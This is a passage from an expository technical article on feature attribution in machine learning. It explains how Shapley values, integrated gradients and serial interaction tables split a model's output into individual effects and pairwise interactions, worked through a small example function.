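# Separating individual effects from pairwise interactions in model explanations

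## How attribution scores mix individual effects with interactions

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For example, if a model predicts the probability that a loan applicant will default, an attribution method gives a score to each feature the model used, such as the applicant's income and debts. Engineers use these scores to debug models, and a lender or a doctor can use them to check the reasons behind a single decision.

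Features often work together. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) defines an interaction as occurring when the effect of one feature on the outcome depends on the state of another. It gives the phrase "not good" as a simple example, because the two words together produce a negative sentiment that "good" would not produce without "not". A feature's individual effect, or main effect, is what it does without the others. The most popular attribution methods return one score per feature, and that score usually adds together some individual effect and some interaction. Other methods also score pairs of features to separate the two kinds of effect, but some of these still count part of the interaction as individual effect.

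### Features, baselines and masking

A model is a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), and returns one number, f(x). For a classifier, which returns a number for every class, f(x) is the number for the class of interest.

Saying that a feature contributed something requires a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so practitioners choose a reference input b, the baseline, whose values stand for "feature absent". A common baseline for images is an all-black picture, and for text it can be zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other options, including the average of the data and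 a blurred copy of the image.

Masking means keeping a set S of features, replacing all the others with their baseline values, and running the model on the result. Let f(S) be the output. Keeping every feature gives the ordinary prediction, and keeping none gives the output at the baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods work by simulating the removal of features. Instead of using a fixed baseline, a method can average the model's output over the values that the missing features tend to take, given the ones that remain. The two approaches can produce different scores when features are correlated. All the calculations below use a fixed baseline.

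Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use a function small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = x1 + x1·x2²

Take the input x = (2, 3) and the baseline b = (0, 0). With two features there are four masked outputs:

- neither feature present: f(0, 0) = 0
- only x1 present: f(2, 0) = 2
- only x2 present: f(0, 3) = 0
- both present: f(2, 3) = 2 + 2·9 = 20

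Alone, x1 raises the output by 2. Alone, x2 does nothing, because it enters the function only in a product with x1. Together they raise the output by 20, which is 18 more than the sum of what each does alone. These 18 units come from the term x1·x2², and they are the interaction. (With more features, a "pure" effect needs a more careful definition, but for two features this subtraction is enough.)

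The division into 2 and 18 depends on the baseline, so a feature's effect "alone" means little unless the baseline is known. With a baseline of (0, 3) instead, x2 already has its real value at the start, so changing x1 alone raises the output from 0 to 20 and no interaction remains. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x1·x2, and rightly treat both answers as valid because each describes a different comparison.

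Most methods aim for a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and game theorists call efficiency. The scores of all features should sum to f(x) − f(b), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 20 here. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue that completeness gives the size of a score its meaning. If the scores sum to the total change, a score of 5 accounts for 5 units of that change. Without completeness, the scores only rank the features.

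### Three ways to score a feature

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint payoff among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind the widely used SHAP software, brought the idea into mainstream practice.

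Imagine that the features arrive one at a time, each switching from its baseline value to its real value on arrival. Note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders of arrival. As a formula:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The left-hand bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The right-hand bracket is the change from adding i to S. When absent features are set to a fixed baseline, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley.

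Two features have two orders. If x1 arrives before x2, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and x2 then raises it from 2 to 20. If x2 arrives before x1, it changes nothing, and x1 then adds all 20. The averages are

φ_1 = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 and φ_2 = (18 + 0)/2 = 9.

The two scores, 11 and 9, sum to 20, as completeness requires. The 11 consists of the individual effect of 2 plus half the interaction, and the 9 is the other half. Whichever feature is added last is credited with the whole interaction of 18, and each feature is added last in one of the two orders, so each receives 9 on average. More generally, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value splits each pure interaction equally among the features that take part in it, so three interacting features would get a third each.

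The main drawback is that an exact calculation needs all 2^d masked outputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so larger problems require sampling. Masked inputs, such as a picture that is half photograph and half black, may also resemble nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this can distort the scores.

**Gradient × input** is much cheaper. The gradient ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. The method multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

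φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show why the multiplication matters with a model of two investments, where the final capital is 1.05 times the first sum plus 10 times the second. The gradient for the second investment is nearly ten times that for the first. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

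In the running example the gradient for x1 is 1 + x2² = 10, and the gradient for x2 is 2·x1·x2 = 12. So

φ_1 = 2·10 = 20 and φ_2 = 3·12 = 36.

The scores sum to 56, but the output is only 20. The excess comes entirely from the interaction term, x1·x2², which is worth 18. If x1 grows by one percent, the term also grows by one percent, so x1's score includes the 18 once. If x2 grows by one percent, the term grows by about two percent because of the square, so x2's score includes the 18 twice. The term therefore adds 54 to the sum, and the individual effect, which the method counts correctly, adds the remaining 2.

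Sarpong and Commey write that gradient × input is complete only when the model is linear. This condition is slightly too strict. Ancona and colleagues' results imply that the scores also sum correctly, with a zero baseline, for a network without bias terms whose units all use the ReLU function (which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise). Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The scores need this property to sum correctly, and the running example lacks it.

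**Integrated gradients** is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to repair a related fault. They consider a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and gradient × input gives x a score of zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to collect the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input instead of reading it off at the end:

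φ_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α·(x − b)) dα

The number α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line.

In the running example the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient for x1 at such a point is 1 + 9α², which averages 1 + 3 = 4. The gradient for x2 is 2·(2α)·(3α) = 12α², which also averages 4. Multiplying by the distance each feature travels gives

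φ_1 = 2·4 = 8 and φ_2 = 3·4 = 12.

The sum must again be 20, because the features' contributions on each small step along the line add up to the change in f over that step, and these changes add up to f(x) − f(b). Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations are enough to approximate the integral for a real network.

Integrated Gradients gives x1 a third of the interaction and x2 two thirds, following their exponents in x1·x2², which are 1 and 2. The Shapley value cannot reflect the exponents because its formula uses x2 only at 0 and 3. At both points x2² equals 3·x2, so replacing one with the other would leave every Shapley score unchanged. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) derived both splits for a model with the same kind of term and proved that the two methods agree whenever every interaction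 in the model is a plain product such as x1·x2.

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 11 = 2 + 9 | 9 = 0 + 9 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 = 2 + 6 | 12 = 0 + 12 | 20 |
| Gradient × input | 20 = 2 + 18 | 36 = 0 + 36 | 56 |

In each sum, the left-hand number is the individual effect and the right-hand number comes from the interaction. The individual effects are 2 and 0 in every row. The methods differ only in how they handle the interaction, but this reverses the ranking, with x1 the more important feature by the Shapley value and the less important one by integrated gradients. Feng and colleagues found modest differences in their own simulations and concluded that the choice between the two methods can rest on convenience and applicability. That seems reasonable for a rough ranking, but less so when most of the output comes from the interaction,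 as it does here.

### What one number per feature leaves out

The scores 11 and 9 alone are not enough to recover the 2 and the 18. A second model, g(x) = 5.5·x1 + 3·x2, also returns 20 at the input (2, 3) and has the same Shapley scores, but it has no interaction. Setting x2 to zero lowers the output of g by 9, which is x2's score, but lowers the output of f by 18, twice that score.

Other attribution scores share this difficulty with the Shapley value. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that measuring the influence of x1 on a function of x1 and x2 requires either fixing x2 or averaging over it. In the running example, x1 adds 2 when x2 is absent and 20 when x2 is present. Both values are correct, so a single score has to be one of them or some compromise. The Shapley value, 11, is their average.

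Ancona and colleagues generalized this result. For gradient × input, integrated gradients and the other methods they compared, the scores of every group of features sum to the drop in output from removing that group only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. A list of d numbers has too few degrees of freedom to record what happens when features act jointly. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the full input and records the drop, is correct for single features by construction, but not for groups. In the running example, it gives 20 for x1 and 18 for x2. These sum to 38, which counts the interaction twice because removing either feature removes it.

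Attribution scores can also hide whether features interact. *Shapley Sets* (2023) takes the function X1 + 2·X2·X3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. All three features receive the same Shapley value, although X1 acts alone and the other two act only as a pair. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) trained a network on the "exclusive or" function, whose output is high when exactly one of two switches is on. The output is low when both switches are off because neither has any effect, and low when both are on because their positive effects cancel. Integrated gradients gives identical scores in these two cases. A score for the pair distinguishes them because it is negative when both switches are on.

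The same confusion occurs with ordinary data. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, by the developers of the software package shapiq, discusses a model of Californian house prices that predicts $454,000 for a house near San Francisco. Longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values. When the interaction between them is scored separately, longitude keeps a large individual effect, which the developers attribute to the nearby ocean, while latitude's contribution comes entirely from its interaction with longitude. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) starts from the same criticism of single scores and sorts the features of a prediction by how they act into six types, with labels such as "standalone", "amplified" and "gated".

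### A table of pairwise scores

The usual remedy replaces the list of d scores with a d × d table. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the now-common layout, with main effects on the diagonal and interactions off it. Baniecki and colleagues write φ_{j→i} for the influence of feature j on the score of feature i. The diagonal entry φ_{i→i} is the part of feature i's score that is due to feature i itself, and an off-diagonal entry such as φ_{2→1} is the part of x1's score that is due to x2. The entries φ_{2→1} and φ_{1→2} can differ. With integrated gradients, for instance, the interaction adds 6 units to the score of x1 and 12 to the score of x2.

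The entries in row i should sum to the ordinary score of i:

φ_i = φ_{i→i} + Σ_{j≠i} φ_{j→i}

The table then keeps everything in the list and adds a breakdown of each score. If the underlying method is complete, the whole table also sums to f(x) − f(b). Janizek and colleagues insist on this last property because, they argue, the scale of an interaction is otherwise unclear. They interpret the diagonal as what remains of a feature's score after subtracting its interactions with all other features. This interpretation is only as accurate as the off-diagonal entries, because each row has a fixed sum and any interaction missing from those entries is therefore included in the diagonal.

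For the Shapley scores of the running example, the table should look like this:

| | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | φ_{1→1} = 2 | φ_{2→1} = 9 | φ_1 = 11 |
| Score of x2 | φ_{1→2} = 9 | φ_{2→2} = 0 | φ_2 = 9 |

With integrated gradients the diagonal should be the same, and the off-diagonal entries should be 6 and 12. (A table for gradient × input can have the right diagonal too, but its off-diagonal entries will sum to 54, because the row sums already overcount the interaction.)

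A good table for any complete method therefore has 2 on the diagonal and 18 off it, however the method divides the 18 between the two directions. Two well-known methods, the serial Shapley value and integrated Hessians, do not produce such a table. The serial Shapley value applies the Shapley value to its own output, and integrated Hessians, by Janizek and colleagues, does the same with integrated gradients. Both have correct row sums, but they leave part of the 18 on the diagonal, where a user will mistake it for individual effect. Both even give a positive diagonal score to x2, which does nothing by itself. Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage.

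## What counts as a pure individual effect

We need to know what belongs on the diagonal before we can say that a method leaves part of the interaction there. Plain subtraction was enough for the two features in the running example, but a group of three contains three pairs and three single features whose effects overlap.

### The Möbius transform

The Möbius transform is a formula that handles groups of any size. For every group T of features it gives a number m_T, the part of the output that needs all members of T present and that no smaller group accounts for:

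m_T = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} · f(S)

The sum runs over every subset S of T, including T itself and the empty set. The sign is plus if S lacks an even number of T's members and minus if it lacks an odd number. For two features the formula gives four terms:

- m_∅ = f(∅)
- m_1 = f({1}) − f(∅)
- m_2 = f({2}) − f(∅)
- m_12 = f({1, 2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅)

The last line adds f(∅) back because both of the subtracted outputs contain it. In the running example, the four masked outputs are 0, 2, 0 and 20, so m_∅ = 0, m_1 = 2, m_2 = 0 and m_12 = 20 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 18. For a group of three, the formula takes the output with all three features present, subtracts the outputs for the three pairs, adds the outputs for the three single features and subtracts the baseline output.

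The pure effects of all groups inside S add up to f(S). Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that no other set of numbers has this property. The transform therefore loses no information, but it has 2^d terms, which are too many to compute or read when there are many features.

Game theorists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who described them in 1963. A coalition's dividend is its value minus the sum of the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members.

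A feature's pure individual effect is the change from adding it when all other features are absent. Fumagalli and colleagues contrast this with its full effect, which is the change from adding it when all other features are present. Occlusion, for instance, reports full effects. Because a full effect includes every interaction in which the feature takes part, it cannot serve as the individual effect in a table that lists interactions separately.

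### Synergy functions and the uniqueness theorem

The Möbius transform gives numbers for one input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the input vary, so that each m_T becomes a function of x, which they call the synergy function of T. In the running example with a zero baseline, the synergy function is x1 for x1, zero for x2, and x1·x2² for the pair. At (2, 3) these functions equal 2, 0 and 18.

This allows a definition of a pure interaction that does not mention the formula. A function is a pure interaction of a group if it varies with every feature in the group and with no other, and equals zero whenever any feature of the group is at its baseline value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function splits into such pieces in exactly one way. One could also write the running example as 10·x1 + x1·(x2² − 9), which would make x1's individual effect 20 and the interaction zero at (2, 3). But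 the second term equals −9·x1 when x2 is zero, so it is not a pure interaction for a zero baseline. (It is one for the baseline (0, 3).)

Their main theorem concerns methods that score every possible group of features. Only one such method satisfies these four conditions:

- Completeness: the scores of all groups sum to f(x) − f(b).
- Null feature: if the model ignores a feature, every group containing that feature scores zero.
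- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if a group scores zero for a function g, adding g to f leaves the group's score for f unchanged.
- Baseline test for interactions: if varying the features of a group never changes the output while all other features stay at the baseline, the group scores zero.

That one method is the synergy function. The theorem's linearity condition is deliberately weaker than ordinary linearity, which requires the scores for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their scores in every case.

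Of the four conditions, only the baseline test rules out leakage. A method could meet the other three and still move, say, a tenth of every pairwise interaction to each of the pair's two members. In the running example, x1 would then score 3.8, x2 would score 1.8 and the pair would score 14.4. These scores still sum to 20, and the method is linear and gives a score of zero to features that don't affect the output. But x2 never changes the output while x1 is at its baseline, so x2 must score zero to pass the baseline test. Although x2 matters a great deal once x1 is present, the pair's score already records that. Counting it in x2's individual score as well would leave no score for what x2 does alone.

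The proof goes from smaller groups to larger ones. For a group S, let f_S be the model with every feature outside S masked. The difference f − f_S is zero whenever the features outside S are at the baseline, so by the baseline test, S scores zero for this difference. By the linearity condition, S therefore has the same score for f as for f_S.

If S is a single feature i, the masked model depends only on i, so every other group scores zero by the null feature condition. By completeness, i then scores f({i}) − f(∅). If S is a pair, the previous step gives the scores of its two members, and by completeness the pair gets the remainder, which is 20 − 2 − 0 = 18 in the running example. The scores of single features and pairs determine those of triples in the same way, and so on up to the group of all features. Each group therefore has only one possible score, which is the value given by the Möbius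 transform.

### The baseline test for methods that stop at pairs

Most interaction methods score only groups of up to k features. The d × d table has k = 2, with single features on the diagonal and pairs off it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state a second version of the baseline test for such methods. If a function is a pure interaction of at most k features, every smaller group of those features must score zero. Together with completeness and the null feature condition, this assigns the whole interaction to the group of features it involves.

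Leakage is a fault under this criterion. The term x1·x2² is a pure interaction of two features, and a pairwise table has entries for the pair, so all 18 units belong off the diagonal. The serial Shapley value and integrated Hessians both fail the criterion. It does not determine how to divide the 18 units between φ_{2→1} and φ_{1→2}, because it treats the pair as a single group. It also does not cover interactions among more than k features, which have no entry of their own.

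### How the baseline changes the answer

The theorem guarantees one answer for each baseline, but the answers can differ greatly between baselines. For the function x1·x2 at the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) makes the whole output of 6 a pure interaction, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. With the baseline (1, 1), the output is 1 when both features are masked, 2 when only x2 is masked, 3 when only x1 is masked, and 6 when neither is masked. The individual effects are 2 − 1 = 1 for x1 and 3 − 1 = 2 for x2, and the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

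A rectangle with sides x1 and x2 shows why, since its area is x1·x2. Widening a 1 × 1 square to 2 adds an area of 1, and raising its height to 3 instead adds an area of 2. Doing both adds these two strips plus a corner piece of area 2, which exists only if both sides grow. If both sides start at 0, neither change adds any area without the other. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formulas for starting sides b1 and b2. The individual effect of x1 is b2·(x1 − b1), and the interaction is (x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2).

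The running example changes just as much. With the baseline (1, 1), its masked outputs are 2, 4, 10 and 20, so x1 has an individual effect of 2, x2 has an individual effect of 8, and their interaction is 8. Whether a positive diagonal score for x2 is an error therefore depends on the baseline the method used. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the baseline represents the absence of the features. They concede that some models may have no such baseline, and that these methods may then be a poor way to explain them.

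### How the output scale changes the answer

The same model can look additive or interactive depending on the units of its output. The logarithm turns products into sums, so log(x1·x2) = log x1 + log x2. With the baseline (1, 1), the interaction disappears:

| x1·x2 at (2, 3) | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) | Baseline (1, 1), log of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effect of x1 | 0 | 1 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
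| Individual effect of x2 | 0 | 2 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Interaction | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The running example behaves the same way because it equals x1·(1 + x2²). From the baseline (1, 1), its output rises tenfold, from 2 to 20. Moving x1 doubles the output and moving x2 multiplies it by five, which together account for the whole increase.

Users of classifiers face this choice when they decide whether to explain a probability p or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds, starting from even odds. The features do not interact on that scale, but the probability rises from 50% to 88% with one feature and to 98% with both. The second feature adds 10 percentage points instead of 38, which is an interaction of −28 points. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that in a model that is additive in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value for the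 log-odds does not depend on the values of the other features, but its Shapley value for the probability does. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a similar result for the Cox model, a standard tool for predicting the time until an event such as death. Its simplest version has no interactions in the logarithm of the risk, but it has them in the risk itself and in the probability of survival.

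Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. One of their examples uses lung cancer risks from Gustavsson et al. (2002). Compared with people who neither smoked nor had asbestos exposure, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked, 10.2 times for people who only had asbestos exposure and 43.1 times for people with both. If the effects were additive, the risk for people with both would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9 times as high, so the interaction is positive on this scale, though not statistically significant. If the effects multiplied, it would be about 221 times as high, so the interaction is clearly negative on a logarithmic scale.

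The purpose of the analysis can decide between the two scales. Gustavsson and colleagues wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on how many extra cases smoking causes, so the additive scale is relevant. Berrington de González and Cox also warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret. The same advice applies to model explanations. A lender who sets a limit on the probability of default has reason to explain the probability, even if the log-odds would give a simpler table.

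Some interactions survive any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, identifies these as crossover interactions, in which the order of the outcomes under one factor depends on the level of the other. For example, in the "exclusive or" of two switches, turning one switch on raises the output if the other is off and lowers it if the other is on. Rescaling can't remove this interaction without changing the order of the outputs, because it would have to turn a rise into a fall.

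By this standard, the interaction in the running example is robust at the baseline (0, 0), where x2 changes nothing when x1 is absent and raises the output from 2 to 20 when x1 is present. A rescaling can change the size of that increase but cannot reduce it to zero. At the baseline (1, 1), x2 raises the output in both cases, and taking the logarithm makes the two increases equal.

Removable interactions are common in real data. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether genetic effects on 32 traits differ between men and women in UK Biobank, a large British health database (*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*). They found 188 significant interactions on the usual scales. Taking logarithms removed 23% of them, and 46% disappeared under some power transformation. A highly significant interaction for height disappeared on the log scale, apparently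 because genes change height by a percentage and men are taller on average. The interactions for testosterone, whose biology differs between the sexes, largely remained on every scale.

### Averaging over data instead of choosing a baseline

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) represents an absent feature by averaging over data. It uses the same inclusion-exclusion formula, but f(S) is now the average output when the features in S keep their real values and the others vary as they do in the data. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the Möbius transform of these averages gives the functional ANOVA effects at the input. If the data consist of a single baseline point, these effects are again the synergy functions.

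Suppose that the data for the running example consist of four equally common rows:

- (0, −1), with output 0
- (0, 3), with output 0
- (2, −1), with output 4
- (2, 3), with output 20

The overall average, 6, replaces f(∅). The rows with x1 = 2 average 12, and the rows with x2 = 3 average 10. The individual effects at (2, 3) are 12 − 6 = 6 and 10 − 6 = 4, and the interaction is 20 − 12 − 10 + 6 = 4.

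Using the average row, (1, 1), as a fixed baseline gave 2, 8 and 8. Averaging over the data gives different results because x2² averages 5, while the square of the average x2 is 1. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree if the features are independent and the function contains only plain products such as x1·x2.

Averaging removes the need to pick one special point, and when the features are independent, it also splits the variance of the model's output into a separate share for each group of features. However, *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that the decomposition is unique only after one fixes a probability distribution for the features. The same model can therefore have different pure effects in two populations whose features are distributed differently.

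When features are correlated, we must also choose how to vary the absent ones. Suppose that only the rows (0, −1) and (2, 3) occur, and that the model is g(x) = x1. The marginal version of functional ANOVA varies absent features regardless of the features that are present. It correctly gives x2 an effect of zero, because the model does not use x2. In general, though, it has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as (2, −1).

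The conditional version averages only over rows that match the features present. Every row with x2 = 3 also has x1 = 2, so fixing x2 alone raises the average output from 1 to 2, just as fixing x1 does. Both features therefore receive an individual effect of 1, and the computed interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, even though the model has no interaction.

Fumagalli and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with four features, one of which was irrelevant to the outcome. When the correlation between features reached 0.9, the conditional version gave all four features equally large pure individual effects. Langbein and colleagues use the common description of marginal explanations as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". The marginal version is better for finding out how a model combines its inputs, because it cannot assign an effect to a feature that the model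 does not use.

Statisticians have also tried to repair the decomposition for dependent features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) confirms that the usual conditional formula does not isolate pure interactions when features are dependent, and traces an alternative to Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007). This alternative requires the effect of each group of features to be uncorrelated with the effects of the smaller groups inside it. Under suitable assumptions about the data, the resulting decomposition is again essentially unique.

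Those assumptions fail when many combinations of values never occur. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) attributes the resulting ambiguity to the data, so every decomposition of this type has it. In the two-row example, which is an extreme case, x1 always equals (x2 + 1)/2, so we cannot tell from the rows alone whether the output comes from x1 or x2.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

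Every pure effect with a fixed baseline is computed from outputs on masked inputs, where a model may behave strangely. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. Such errors leaned consistently towards "healthy". Without any arithmetic error, the Möbius transform would assign this change to the irrelevant regions or to their interactions with the tumour.

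In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain more precisely what is wrong with such scores. They imagine a language model that learns to judge the sentiment of single words. To remove a word, one replaces it with a mask marker that never appeared in training. The model's output for this marker is f(∅), which enters every pure individual effect. People expect a feature's score to reflect what the model learned from data, but f(∅), though a fact about the trained model, depends largely on the model's random starting weights and its designers' settings.

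One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with at least half of its words removed. The models became much more robust to masking and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average over six datasets. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with predictions on complete ones. On medical images, text and tables, this often matched or beat remedies that require more computation, including retraining. But both remedies change the masked outputs, so the pure effects describe the retrained or corrected model instead of the original.

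## Applying the Shapley value twice

We can now check the diagonal of a particular method's table against the pure effects. An attribution score is itself a function of the input, because changing x1 or x2 changes φ_1. Serial methods therefore compute the score φ_i of a feature, then apply the same attribution method to φ_i as if it were the model's output. The second application returns a number for every feature j, including i itself, which becomes the entry φ_{j→i} of the table. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call such methods recursive.

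If the attribution method is complete, the entries in row i sum to the value of φ_i at the input minus its value at the baseline. At the baseline no feature has changed, so φ_i is zero there, and the row sums to φ_i at the input.

The serial Shapley value needs no more model runs than an exact Shapley value, because the second application only recombines the same masked outputs.

### A matrix of what players are worth to each other

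The construction is older than its use in machine learning. In *The value of a player in n-person games*, Hausken and Mohr (2001) split each player's Shapley value into contributions from all the players and arranged these in a matrix. An entry is positive if one player benefits another, negative if it harms the other, and zero if it makes no difference. They illustrated the matrix with the voting procedure of the European Council of Ministers from 1981 to 1995.

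Player j's worth to player i is calculated by applying the Shapley value twice. The first application gives what i would receive if only the members of a coalition S played, for every possible S. This is i's Shapley value in the smaller game, or zero if i is not a member of S. These payments define a new game, and j's Shapley value in that game is j's worth to i.

Suppose two partners earn 1 if both take part and nothing otherwise. The first application of the Shapley value gives each partner 1/2 if both take part and 0 otherwise. Each of these payments also depends on both partners, so the second application splits it equally between them. All four entries of the matrix are 1/4, so each partner contributes as much to its own payment as to the other's, although neither can earn anything alone.

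Baniecki and colleagues prove that this matrix is the serial Shapley value. Hausken and Mohr remove the players outside S, while masking keeps those features in the game and sets them to the baseline. Feature i gets the same score either way, because adding a masked feature changes nothing, and crossing out the masked features from a random order of all d features leaves a random order of the members of S. The second step is the same in both definitions.

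### The running example

The first application has to score x1 and x2 on each of the four masked inputs:

| Features present | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 11 | 9 |

When only x1 is present, it adds 2 in either order of arrival, so its score is 2. When only x2 is present, neither feature changes the output. The last row contains the ordinary Shapley values.

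The second application treats the column of x1's scores as the outputs of a model. If x1 arrives first, its score rises from 0 to 2, and the arrival of x2 then raises it from 2 to 11. If x2 arrives first, the score stays at 0 until x1 arrives and raises it to 11. The averages are

φ_{1→1} = (2 + 11)/2 = 6.5 and φ_{2→1} = (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5.

In the column of x2's scores, the first feature to arrive changes nothing and the second raises the score from 0 to 9. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so both entries are 9/2 = 4.5. The complete table is:

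| | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Score of x2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The diagonal should contain 2 and 0, the individual effects of x1 and x2. But each of the four entries also includes a quarter of the interaction, 18/4 = 4.5, so half of the interaction is on the diagonal. As a result, x2's diagonal entry is 4.5 instead of 0, which is more than twice the true individual effect of x1.

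### How the order of arrival causes leakage

The error comes entirely from the ordering in which x2 is added before x1. While x1 is at its baseline value, its score is zero regardless of the other features, so adding x2 doesn't change that score. Adding x1 then raises its score from 0 to 11. The method counts the whole increase as the influence of x1 on its own score, but 9 of the 11 units exist only because x2 is already present.

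The other order gives the correct division. With x1 present from the start, its score is 2, and x2 adds 9. The serial Shapley value averages this division with one that assigns all 11 to x1 and 0 to x2.

Baniecki and colleagues attribute leakage to serial methods varying both features jointly. The entry φ_{2→1} should measure how x2 influences the score of x1, but the second application also moves x1 between its baseline and its real value. If x2 arrives before x1, x1 has no score yet for x2 to influence. Keeping x1 present throughout removes this faulty order. With any number of features, feature j arrives before feature i in half of all orders, and in those orders j gets no credit for its influence on i's score.

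Nonserial methods can also have this problem. Baniecki and colleagues also examine the bivariate Shapley value, which Masoomi and colleagues proposed in 2022. For each feature i, it sets the model's output to zero unless i is present and divides the result among all features, including i. For x2 in the running example, the output counts only when both features are present, so the method divides the 20 equally between the two features. The diagonal score of x2 is therefore 10, which is further from zero than the serial score of 4.5.

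### Interactions of any size

The result for two features follows from a general rule. The Shapley value gives each of s interacting features 1/s of their pure interaction, because each is equally likely to be added last. Each feature's share is still a pure interaction of the same s features. For example, half of x1·x2² is still zero when either feature is zero. The second application therefore divides each share equally again, so every entry of the table that involves only these features receives 1/s² of the interaction.

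We can also think of the two applications as two independent random orders of the features. For an interaction among s features, the entry φ_{j→i} receives the interaction when i is last in the first order and j is last in the second, which has probability 1/s². The diagonal receives it when the same feature is last both times, which has probability 1/s. The diagonal therefore gets half of every interaction between two features, a third among three and a quarter among four.

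Adding up all the groups in which a feature takes part gives the whole table:

φ_{i→i} = m_i + Σ_T m_T / |T|², over all groups T of two or more features that contain i

φ_{j→i} = Σ_T m_T / |T|², over all groups T that contain both i and j

Swapping i and j doesn't change the second formula, so the table is symmetric, and the columns of Hausken and Mohr's matrix sum to the Shapley values just as the rows do. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report a single score for each pair, which is the sum of the (i, j) and (j, i) entries and therefore contains 2/s² of each interaction.

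The formula also shows what the table gets right. If no interaction involves both i and j, their off-diagonal entry is zero. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* tested this with integrated gradients, for which the off-diagonal entries have the same property. Its authors fitted a model to 500 noisy samples of the function

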